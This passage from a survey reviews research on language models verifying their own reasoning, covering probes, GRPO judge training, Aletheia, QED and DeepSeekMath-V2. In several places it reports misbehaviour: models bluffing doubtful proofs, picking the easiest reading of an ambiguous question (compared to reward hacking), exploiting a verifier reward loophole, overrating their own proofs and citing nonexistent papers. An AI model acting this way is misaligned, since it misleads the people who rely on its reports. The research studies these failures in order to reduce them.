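2. For each step of the model's written reasoning, they construct a graph of the tokens and features that influenced the output, and how strongly.
3. They summarise the graph in numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.
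4. A separate classifier, which has learned from steps labelled right or wrong, uses these numbers to judge the step.

The tasks were true-or-false logic expressions, arithmetic expressions and school maths problems (GSM8K). The table gives each method's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

| Task | Best other method | CRV trained on this task | CRV trained on one other task | CRV trained on all three |
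|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 58.8% | 75.9% | 45.8% or 61.6% | 65.2% |
| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 92.5% | 55.1% or 69.6% | 90.5% |
| School maths | 62.6% | 70.2% | 44.4% or 57.0% | 70.6% |

CRV did best on every task when it had trained on that task or on all three. However, a classifier trained on one kind of problem was often close to guessing on another, so the network does not seem to produce one general signal of error. Even with its good scores, CRV would have to flag 37% of the right steps in arithmetic and 80% in school maths to catch 95% of the wrong ones. The labels for school maths came from a larger Llama model, so the classifier partly learned to predict another model's judgments. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation for routine use.

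In one example, the researchers used CRV to repair an error in evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). Llama correctly found that 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied by 7 before adding 7, and answered 105. CRV flagged the multiplication, and the researchers traced it to a highly active feature associated with multiplying. When they set that feature to zero, Llama added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. Such repairs are therefore possible, but two examples are too few to show how often they would work.

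In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion weights answered "yes" to all 1,200 verification questions, although "no" was correct for half of them. A simple probe on the model's hidden states separated the two groups of questions with an AUROC of 96.4%, so the network contained most of the information needed for a correct verdict.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in maths solutions by Qwen2.5-3B. A probe predicted which solutions were wrong with an AUROC of 95%, but the model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. The researchers then tried to use the probe's signal to improve the answers. Shifting the hidden states away from the error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Using the probe to choose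 among 12 solutions gave 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for taking the most common answer. Asking the model to retry only the solutions known to be wrong added one percentage point.

A probe might detect only that a problem is hard, which would not require the network to have checked anything. Yuan and colleagues tested this by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem, and found that a moderate difference remained in three of five models.

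Much of the signal may also be visible in the text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared a probe with a classifier that used only 11 features of the written reasoning, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked. On two Qwen3 reasoning models, the probe's AUROC was 81%, while the text classifier's was 77% to 78%. For the larger model, the probe missed 81% of the failures in which a single step had made a correct answer almost unreachable. No single probe located that step better than a simple rule that always guessed a late one, so the probes could detect that a solution was probably wrong but could not reliably show where to repair it.

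### Training for one job only

If solving and judging were the same ability, training a model to do one should also improve the other. Yuxin Chen and colleagues tested this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They trained one copy of each only to solve maths problems and another only to judge its own solutions.

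Both kinds of training used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes eight responses, and a program gives each one a reward. The training then calculates each response's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a right response earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of the eight are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes tokens in responses with a positive advantage more probable and tokens in responses with a negative advantage less probable. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and provide no training signal.

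In solver training, the program compares the model's final answer with an answer key. In judge training, the model first solves problems, and the program uses the key to label its solutions as correct or incorrect. The model then receives a problem with one of these solutions, judges whether the solution is correct, and earns a reward only if its verdict matches the label. The researchers used equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so always giving the same verdict would be right only half the time. They left out problems that the model never solved. Judge training gives no reward for solving a problem, but the labels still come from an external check.

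After 1,000 training steps, the researchers tested how often each model gave the correct verdict on a solution. A coin toss would score 50%.

| Model | Before training | After solver training | After judge training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the smallest model to solve problems made almost no difference to how well it judged solutions, and the 3B model became a worse judge. But the 7B model's judging improved nearly as much from solver training as from judge training, so the two abilities are not separate at every size. A different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, wrote the solutions in this test, so the table measures judging in general rather than self-verification. Chen and colleagues also tracked how well the 1.5B model judged its own solutions, and again only judge training helped.

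The effect in the other direction was more surprising. The next table shows average accuracy on six sets of maths problems and average solution length.

| Model | Accuracy after solver training | Accuracy after judge training | Tokens after solver training | Tokens after judge training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

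Models trained only as judges solved, on average, about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and the judge-trained 7B model used about a quarter as many tokens as the solver-trained one. It scored higher than the solver-trained model on MATH500 (74.7% against 70.9%) but lower on the AIME 2025 competition (11.7% against 18.1%). For the smallest model, the solver-training result was also easy to match because that training helped so little. Scored on its most common answer to each MATH500 problem, the model got 52.2% before training, 54.2% after solver training and 55.2% after judge training.

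Chen and colleagues suggest that judge training helps a model notice errors as it works and so waste less text on pointless checks. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions, and the judge-trained model recovered from them more often than the other two versions. Part of the effect may simply come from extra practice in solving problems, since a model often has to work through a maths problem to judge a solution to it.

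Judge training also made the smallest model's verdicts on its own answers more useful. Adding these verdicts to a majority vote raised scores on three of four problem sets, by 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points. Adding the solver-trained version's verdicts lowered scores on two sets and hardly changed them on the other two.

Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best, raising average accuracy above solver training alone at every size (to 40.3% for the 7B model). Mixing both objectives in each step worked less well. Chen and colleagues tested only small models on maths problems, so their results may not hold for larger models or other subjects. DeepSeekMath-V2 also trains one model for both generating and checking, but on complete proofs.

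A model can also learn to verify answers while hardly improving at generating them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves this for a judge function that scores an answer by how much more probable training has made it. For example, training might raise the probability of each right answer from one in a billion to two in a billion and leave the probabilities of wrong answers almost unchanged. The right answers would then score higher than the wrong ones, but the model would still almost never write one. Learning to judge therefore does not automatically produce the improvement in solving that Chen and colleagues found.

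### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Factual questions give a clearer comparison, because a model can recognise a fact without working anything out. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts that no model could have seen before, for example that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models from four families on ten differently worded statements of each fact. During training, they tested whether the models could produce the answer ("What is the cure?") and verify it ("Is Hoibalbali the cure?"). The verification test also included wrong answers, so a model could not pass by always agreeing.

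Models in every family learned to verify facts before they could produce them. At some points, they verified facts well above chance but generated almost no correct answers. The gap usually closed with more training. After further training on unrelated facts, the models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented facts but remained much better at recognising them.

The researchers then replaced the answers in the training sentences with new ones. The models switched to producing the new answers, but when asked to verify, they accepted both the old and the new. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. It probably arises because no training sentence stated that the old answer was now wrong. A model in this state, used as a verifier, would approve an outdated answer that it would no longer give.

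Larger commercial models showed similar gaps on real facts. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score only 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Given one right score and one wrong score, it would accept only the right one about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) if the two verdicts were independent. More reasoning did not close the gap. The models also had trouble with facts that change often. They were less likely to reject the wrong song for a chart position if that song had held the position a week earlier or later.

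Davidson and colleagues conclude that generating and verifying facts are distinct capabilities. This seems right, since one can improve or decline without the other, even though both depend on the same weights. But their errors can still be correlated. The researchers chose the wrong answers used in these tests, whereas a model checking itself has to judge wrong answers it generated, which it is likely to find plausible. Both capabilities also come from the same training text, so if a false claim appears often in that text, the model will probably repeat it and then approve it.

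## Aletheia: the same model checking in a separate step

If one set of weights can be better at judging an answer than at producing it, a developer may get a useful check by calling the same model again and asking only for a verdict. Google DeepMind designed its mathematics agent Aletheia around such a check. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe how it works. The agent has three parts, and each makes its own calls to the same Gemini base model:

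1. The Generator writes a candidate solution.
2. The Verifier examines the solution and decides whether to approve it.
3. The Reviser rewrites a solution that needs changes.

The three parts run repeatedly until the Verifier approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a preset limit. If the Verifier has approved none by then, Aletheia returns no solution. The Verifier has the same weights as the Generator, but it gets different instructions and is not given the Generator's working.

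Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, so no proof kernel can check them. Feng and colleagues chose prose because formal systems cannot yet state the questions on most research frontiers. Aletheia's one source of outside evidence is web search. Without search, the model often cited papers that did not exist. After it was trained to use search, it made subtler mistakes, such as citing a real 1976 paper for a theorem that the paper does not contain.

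Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had already built a similar solver–verifier pipeline in 2025, using hand-written prompts. It raised GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), so the benefit is not limited to Gemini.

### Hiding the thinking text

Feng and colleagues separated a reasoning model's final output from the long thinking text that came before it. They noticed that, with well-chosen instructions, the model could then recognise flaws it had overlooked while writing. They suggest two possible explanations.

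One explanation is that training rewards bluffing. If a model earns credit for a right answer and none for admitting that it has no solution, it loses nothing by guessing, and it may learn to present a doubtful argument as a finished proof. It doesn't have the same incentive to bluff when it is asked separately to look for errors.

The other is that several pages of thinking text arguing for a wrong solution can make the model more likely to call that solution correct. Hiding those pages removes their influence.

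Feng and colleagues do not decide between these explanations. Giving the Verifier its usual instructions together with the full thinking text could help distinguish them. If the Verifier still found the flaws, the text would not be the main problem.

Under either explanation, a separate step would do little about a false belief stored in the weights. Jin and colleagues tested models on medical images and found that they accepted most of their own wrong answers even in a new conversation.

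### Aletheia against Deep Think

The main evidence for the separate step is a comparison of Aletheia with Gemini Deep Think, a system that explores several ideas in parallel before it answers. Both ran on the same base model, and human experts graded the results. On IMO-ProofBench Advanced, a set of 30 olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored 93% without tools. Deep Think scored lower at every amount of computation tested. Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of the 30 problems and scored 96% on those.

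FutureMath Basic, DeepMind's internal set of doctoral-level exercises, was harder. Aletheia again did better than Deep Think, but it answered fewer than 60% of the problems. Just over 82% of those answers were correct. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer answers in exchange for more reliable ones, because checking a wrong proof takes an expert's time.

The two systems shared a base model, so better weights cannot explain these results. More computation probably doesn't explain them either, because Aletheia beat even Deep Think runs that used more of it, although the researchers could not fix the exact amount Aletheia used. But Aletheia also differs from Deep Think in its revisions, repeated attempts and prompts, so the comparison does not show how much its separate Verifier contributed.

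Another comparison used 13 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The researchers chose these problems because Aletheia had solved them, which guaranteed it a perfect score and excluded any problem that only Deep Think could solve. Deep Think solved eight of the 13 while using about twice as much computation per problem as Aletheia. Aletheia itself might well have solved fewer than 13 on a second run.

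The same selection affects a test on five research papers to which Google's AI systems had contributed. Deep Think reproduced the AI contribution to three of them. It failed on the paper where AI had worked most independently. Aletheia had produced all the mathematics in that paper, which calculates certain constants in arithmetic geometry, without human help.

### 700 open problems

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report a much less selective test. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, and in December 2025 the researchers gave Aletheia all 700 that the site then marked as open. The Verifier let 212 answers through. Mathematicians found 12 of these too ambiguous to grade and sorted the other 200 as follows:

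| Human verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the question Erdős meant | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct as intended | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two-thirds of the graded answers were therefore false acceptances. The Verifier was still useful. Of the 625 problems for which Aletheia had no technically correct or ambiguous answer, it returned a flawed answer to 137 and no answer to 488 (78%). Without the Verifier, the mathematicians would have had up to 700 answers to read.

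The share of accepted answers that are correct, often called precision, was 96% on the olympiad problems and 31.5% here, even counting every technically correct answer as correct. The base model here was older and weaker, but precision would have fallen anyway because so few candidates were right. The strict verifier in the earlier example accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and its precision was 87% when 60% of the candidates were correct. If only 70 of 700 candidates are correct, the same verifier accepts 63 correct answers and 126 wrong ones, so its precision is 33%. Nobody measured these acceptance rates for Aletheia, but the example's counts are close to the actual 63 correct and 137 wrong.

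The loop adds to the problem because every new attempt gives the Verifier another chance to accept a wrong solution, as when GPT-4 repeatedly checked its own plans.

### The misread questions

The 50 answers to the wrong question have a different cause. Aletheia had not received the definitions on Bloom's site, and some technical terms have several valid meanings. "Convolution", for example, can mean more than one way of combining two functions. If the Generator picks the wrong meaning and proves the resulting statement, the proof contains no error for the Verifier to find. The Verifier could catch the mistake only by interpreting the question differently, but it has the same wording and the same model weights as the Generator.

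In other cases, the website or Erdős had left something out of the problem or written it down wrongly, which made it too easy. Problem 75 on the site is an accurate copy from one of Erdős's papers, but the paper's wording was flawed. A verifier with different weights could easily approve the same proof, because it would receive the same faulty problem. A proof kernel would not help either, since it checks a proof against the statement it receives.

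Feng and colleagues found a pattern in some of the misreadings. When a question is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even if an expert would see at once that nobody intended it. They compare this to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task.

The Verifier also could not establish whether a correct answer was new. Of the 13 answers that were correct as intended, five pointed to solutions already in the literature, and four matched earlier work that Aletheia had apparently not consulted. One of these "open" problems was almost identical to a question in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. That left four new solutions, after the researchers found that a fifth was a rediscovery, and they judged that none would make a research paper by itself. Feng and colleagues report that finding out what had already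 been published, and whether the answers addressed the intended questions, took longer than checking the proofs.

### Two runs on FirstProof

In February 2026 a group of academic mathematicians released FirstProof, ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not yet published. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs on these questions. Run A used the base model of Gemini 3 Deep Think, and run B used a Gemini base model from January. "Correct" in the table means that most of the experts consulted considered the proof publishable after minor revisions.

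| Problem | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct (5 of 7 experts) |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No solution | No solution |

Feng and colleagues report six of ten problems solved, counting a problem as solved if either run solved it. Each run produced six proofs, of which four were correct in run A and five in run B, or nine of 12 overall. This is a much higher share than on the Erdős problems, though the agent and its base models had improved in the meantime, and the questions came from mathematicians who already knew the answers.

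The abstentions were also useful because they left no wrong proofs for experts to check. On four problems, Aletheia abstained in both runs, either reporting that it had found no solution or running out of time.

Every proof that Aletheia's Verifier approved then had to pass a further check. For this check, Gemini 3 Deep Think received a new prompt to act as a journal reviewer, work out independently how the problem should be solved, and then go through the proof line by line. This check rejected run B's proof for Problem 3, which is why the table shows no solution there. But it let through all three failures in the table. It marked run B's misreading of Problem 5 and run A's inadequate proof of Problem 8 as correct. It called run A's proof of Problem 7 fixable and wrote a revised version, which was still critically flawed.

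The flawed proof of Problem 7 assumed that if a symmetry of a space swaps all its points in pairs, then the space's Euler characteristic (a whole number that describes its shape) must be even. That can be false unless the space meets certain finiteness conditions, which the proof did not establish. The error looks plausible because the rule is familiar and usually holds. A second review by a related model did not remove it.

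Human experts also misjudged some of these proofs. Three specialists approved run A's proof of Problem 8 after a quick reading, and its gaps were found only in later, closer readings. DeepMind's team, which arranged the grading, also guessed at first that run B's correct proof of Problem 7 was wrong.

### QED and the same-model bias

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source agent of the same name that also separates proving from checking. The team designed it after watching coding agents fail at research mathematics. When a model wrote a proof and checked it in the same session, it tended to accept its own arguments. The team calls this context contamination and blames it for circular reasoning. Their earliest attempts used the same model in separate calls, so the checker did not see the prover's working, but it still missed subtle flaws in the proofs. This is an observation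 from development, not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that hiding the prover's working solves only part of the problem.

In the finished system, the verifier sees only the problem and the proof, and it has a series of narrower tasks:

- It compares the theorem word by word with the original problem, because models sometimes add an assumption or prove only a special case.
- It compares each cited result with the exact statement in the source.
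- It looks for the key original step, which the prover has to mark, because models often describe easy steps at length and call the hard one "clear".
- It checks the logic of every step only after these structural checks.

In An and colleagues' test, Codex with GPT-5.5 did both the proving and the checking, though users can also assign a different model to each. The verifier accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts in the relevant fields upheld all 17.

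This is the best evidence here that a model can judge its own proofs with few false acceptances, but the sample is small. If 16% of the proofs the verifier accepts were wrong, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting 17 out of 17 right. The result also doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

It also doesn't show that QED's design is better than Aletheia's. GPT-5.5 is newer than the model in the Erdős study, and QED's research problems were probably misstated less often because the experts had proposed them themselves. Comparing the theorem with the question word by word would catch a prover that changed the question, but would not have caught the omission in Erdős's own paper.

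### Checking one step at a time

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) argues that a model which reads a whole proof at once can mistake a plausible setting for a justification. Sun's agent splits the proof into small deductions and tries to write each one out in more detail. For every step, it lists the statements from the proof, the results from elsewhere and the routine background facts. Each outside result needs a proof or a precise source.

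A step stays open until the agent has justified everything in it. To call a step flawed, the agent must identify a specific error, such as a false statement, and then recheck that it is more than a quibble. The agent accepts the proof if it has verified every step, and rejects it if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five consecutive rounds.

Sun tested this on 21 AI-written proofs of FirstProof problems, 11 valid and 10 flawed. The agent used OpenAI's Codex 5.4. The table gives averages over three trials.

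| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Flawed proofs accepted (of 10) | Share of accepted proofs that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 2.33 | 78% |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 2 | 79% |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Codex 5.4, step-level agent | 8 | 0 | 100% |

The step-level agent accepted no flawed proofs, but it classified 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, the same number as the simpler sentence-by-sentence method. It caught one more flawed proof than that method but also rejected one more valid one. The valid proofs it rejected relied on conventions that experts in the field take for granted. For example, two of them divided by numbers that are positive in practice but could be zero if the problem is read literally.

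A difference of one proof is too small to show that the extra procedure helps. Sun found that Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted all 21 proofs correctly when simply asked to find flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from public discussions of FirstProof, which would make its score misleading.

The flawed proof that all three simpler methods accepted in every trial was run A's proof of Problem 7. Gemini wrote it and OpenAI's models accepted it, so using a verifier from a different model family did not guarantee that the mistake would be caught. The step-level agent caught it using the same model as two of the methods that failed. As with the medical images, changing the task helped when repeating the general question did not.

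### Independent grading and later agents

DeepMind's own team had organised the grading of Aletheia's proofs. For a second set of ten problems, the organisers of FirstProof ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 mathematicians as referees, who did not know which system had written which proof. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three agents from university teams, but not Aletheia. For seven of the problems, at least one proof was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. One such proof, on random differential equations, used a new approach that impressed the referees.

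The referees often found proofs with the fault that An and colleagues had described. These proofs covered routine parts in great detail but passed over the hardest step, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". Some proofs cited papers that did not contain the claimed results, even though the university agents included citation checks. Several solutions to one problem closely followed an earlier paper by the problem's author, down to its labels, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that an agent can improve on the proofs of the models it calls, but at substantial cost.

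Later agents apply the same kind of check to longer arguments. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) describes two of them, Danus and Ansatz, which keep a shared record of intermediate claims. A language model reviews each claim before it enters the record. Accepting a false claim does more harm in such a system, because later steps may build on it.

Other developers have added formal checks. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI released its Astra model's results on ten open problems, all with certificates in Lean. In December, DeepMind announced that Cogentic, a multi-agent system newer than Aletheia, had proved a case of a 1984 conjecture in number theory by Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reported that DeepMind had published 261 pages of mathematics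 but not yet the Lean code that would let outsiders check the proof by computer.

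## DeepSeekMath-V2: a trained verifier and a verifier of the verifier

Aletheia's developers created a checker by giving a general model new instructions. Another way to get a judge function is to train one on solutions that someone has already marked. The marks give the verifier outside evidence about which solutions are wrong, even if it starts from the same weights as the generator. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied this approach to mathematical proofs, training its model DeepSeekMath-V2 to write proofs, criticise them, and check whether the criticisms were justified.

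### Early trained verifiers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the GSM8K problems and a trained verifier for them. They had a GPT-3 model write 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer. A second GPT-3 model, the verifier, learned from these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. For a new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier rated most likely to be correct. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

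The method had two weaknesses. First, training counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, even when the reasoning was faulty. Second, accuracy rose until the generator wrote about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. The system returns the solution that the verifier rates highest, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution with a very high rating.

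In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) dealt with the first weakness by paying people to label individual steps, collecting 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Their verifier, a version of GPT-4, estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 82%, but if one step drops to 20%, the score falls to 17%.

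The system solved 78.2% of 500 competition problems when this verifier chose among many solutions. On newer science and maths exams, the verifier chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a verifier trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two verifiers were trained on different sets of solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of label differed, and step labels again did better.

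Correctness labels for the individual steps of a solution are expensive to collect. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to avoid the need for them by rewarding a model only for judging whole solutions correctly. It reports that the model, in its written reasoning, also becomes better at judging individual steps.

### A model that judges its own judgments

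Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to train a model to judge responses to such requests almost entirely from its own output. A single model, Llama 3 8B, wrote seven responses to each request and graded each response 11 times on a five-point scale. For the response whose grades varied most, it then compared pairs of its own judgments to decide which was more accurate. Training made the model more likely to produce the preferred responses and judgments.

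After four rounds, a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's responses to those of GPT-4 Turbo 39.4% of the time (adjusted for length), up from 22.9%. Without the third role, which judges the judgments, the same procedure reached only 35.5%, so that role seems to have helped.

But the third role soon developed a bias toward higher grades. When two judgments gave different grades, the model preferred the one with the higher grade 63% of the time in the first round and 97.7% in the second. The average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to distinguish good responses from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. Human rankings helped train the judge at the start, but nothing outside the model corrected the top level after that. This is the regress of judges that Abram Demski described, in which no feedback corrects a fault at the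 highest level.

### Training a verifier on expert scores

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, wanted a verifier for proofs, where a final answer is of little help. Many proof problems have no numerical answer, and a correct number can come from bad reasoning. They collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of these:

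- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier receives a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It writes an analysis that lists any flaws, and then gives a score. If s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's, the first version of its reward was

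reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where "format" is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. For example, a verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof that the expert scored 0 earns 0.5.

This reward has a loophole because it depends on the score but not on the reasons for it. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the expert gives it a score of 0. A verifier could overlook the division, object to a valid induction step instead, and still earn the full reward by giving the proof a 0. Its criticism would not help anyone repair the proof.

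### The meta-verifier

To close the loophole, experts also graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier to predict their grades. The meta-verifier reads the problem, the proof and the analysis. It gives 0 if every flaw in the analysis is invented and 0.5 if only some are. It gives 1 if all the flaws are real, the score fits them and the analysis describes the proof accurately. The verifier's reward became

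reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × meta-verifier's grade.

The invented objection to the induction step now earns nothing, even though the score of 0 is right.

On proofs held back from training, the meta-verifier's average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's own scores for the proofs remained as accurate as before. The verifier seems to have become better at justifying its scores but no better at scoring proofs correctly. However, it had just been trained to earn high grades from the same meta-verifier, so some of the increase could come from learning what the meta-verifier tends to accept.

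A second level makes sense because the meta-verifier has an easier task than the verifier. It tests a specific claim about a specific step, while the verifier has to search a whole proof for an unknown flaw. DeepSeek did not add a third level to check the meta-verifier. The chain of checks ends with the experts, who scored the proofs and graded the analyses.

### What the meta-verifier cannot catch

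The meta-verifier catches false alarms but is instructed to ignore missed errors. If an analysis reports no flaws, the meta-verifier must treat this as reasonable "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. When an expert has scored the proof, the other part of the reward penalises missed errors. For example, a verifier that gives 1 to a proof the expert scored 0 earns 1 − |1 − 0| = 0. For a new proof with no expert score, neither the meta-verifier nor this part of the reward penalises a missed error.

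Missed errors are probably the more serious problem. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared strong and weak models as verifiers. The models accepted correct proofs at similar rates but differed greatly in how many wrong proofs they caught.

The same study shows that expert labels can be wrong too. The researchers reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5 had rejected a proof that human graders had marked as correct. They concluded that GPT-5 had found a critical error in nine of the proofs and a minor error in another nine, and that its objections to the other two were baseless.

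### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

DeepSeek then trained a proof generator, using the verifier's score as the reward. The generator could improve a proof when given the verifier's criticism. But when it had to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to mark the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws.

The generator could probably find the flaws in its proofs, because DeepSeek had started it from the verifier's weights. Both explanations that DeepMind's team suggested for Aletheia could apply here, since the model got no reward for admitting a flaw and had just argued for the proof. Shao and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

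The new reward gives about a quarter of the weight to the self-assessment:

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score.

A response in the wrong format receives zero reward. The verifier assigns the proof score s. The self-assessment score is (1 − |s′ − s|) × the meta-verification grade, where s′ is now the score the generator gives its own proof.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's self-assessment | Calculation | Reward |
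|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Names the real flaws and gives 0 | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | Calls the proof perfect | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Calls the proof perfect | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Reports a fatal flaw and gives 0 | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 0 | 0.76 |

When the generator cannot solve a problem, it now gets a higher reward for reporting the failure than for claiming success. The highest reward still requires a correct proof, so training also encourages the generator to find and fix flaws before it finishes.

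The reward encourages the generator to admit a flaw only when its proof will probably fail. Suppose the verifier will score a proof 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average reward for the self-assessment is 0.24p if the generator calls the proof perfect and at most 0.24(1 − p) if it reports a fatal flaw. Reporting the flaw can give the higher reward only if p is below one half, so a generator whose proof has a 60% chance of passing still does better on average by calling it perfect.

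In the last row of the table, the generator detects an error in the proof that the verifier misses. Reporting the error earns a reward of 0.76, while omitting it earns 1. The reward trains the generator to agree with the verifier, so it encourages honesty only when the verifier is right.

### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new examples to learn from. Experts could not label enough of them quickly, so DeepSeek automated the work:

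1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the system runs m meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score as its label. If no analysis contains a confirmed flaw, the label is 1. In all other cases, DeepSeek discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

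Suppose three of eight analyses give the proof a score of 0, and the majority vote confirms two of those three. If k is 2, the proof gets the label 0, even though most of the analyses found no fatal flaw.

The majority vote therefore decides whether a reported flaw is real, not whether the proof is correct. A subtle error may show up in only one check out of eight, and would lose a direct vote on the proof by seven to one. Huang and colleagues' work on pessimistic verification supports this design. They got better results by rejecting a proof if any verifier found a flaw, while majority voting hardly helped. In their most efficient version, the model checks the whole proof and then smaller and smaller parts of it. With GPT-5-mini, this cut the share of wrong proofs accepted from about 32% to 16%, but also lowered the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 86%.

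DeepSeek replaced all human labels with automatic ones in its last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, but give no rate of agreement. If every analysis misses an error in a proof, the proof gets the label 1 and the verifier trains on it as a correct proof. Each round could therefore make the verifier more likely to miss the same kind of error.

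### One model writes and checks

DeepSeek's final system uses the last version of the generator both to write proofs and to check them. For each problem it writes 64 proofs and analyses each one 64 times. It selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, favouring those that report flaws. From each pair it writes a refined proof. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

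Requiring 64 approvals protects strongly against occasional oversights. If each check independently has a 90% chance of missing an error, all 64 will miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the model misses a certain kind of error 99.9% of the time, a proof containing it has a 94% chance of passing.

Experts graded the best proofs from three competitions:

| Competition | Problems solved | Score |
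|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (US and Canadian undergraduates) | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 118 out of 120 |

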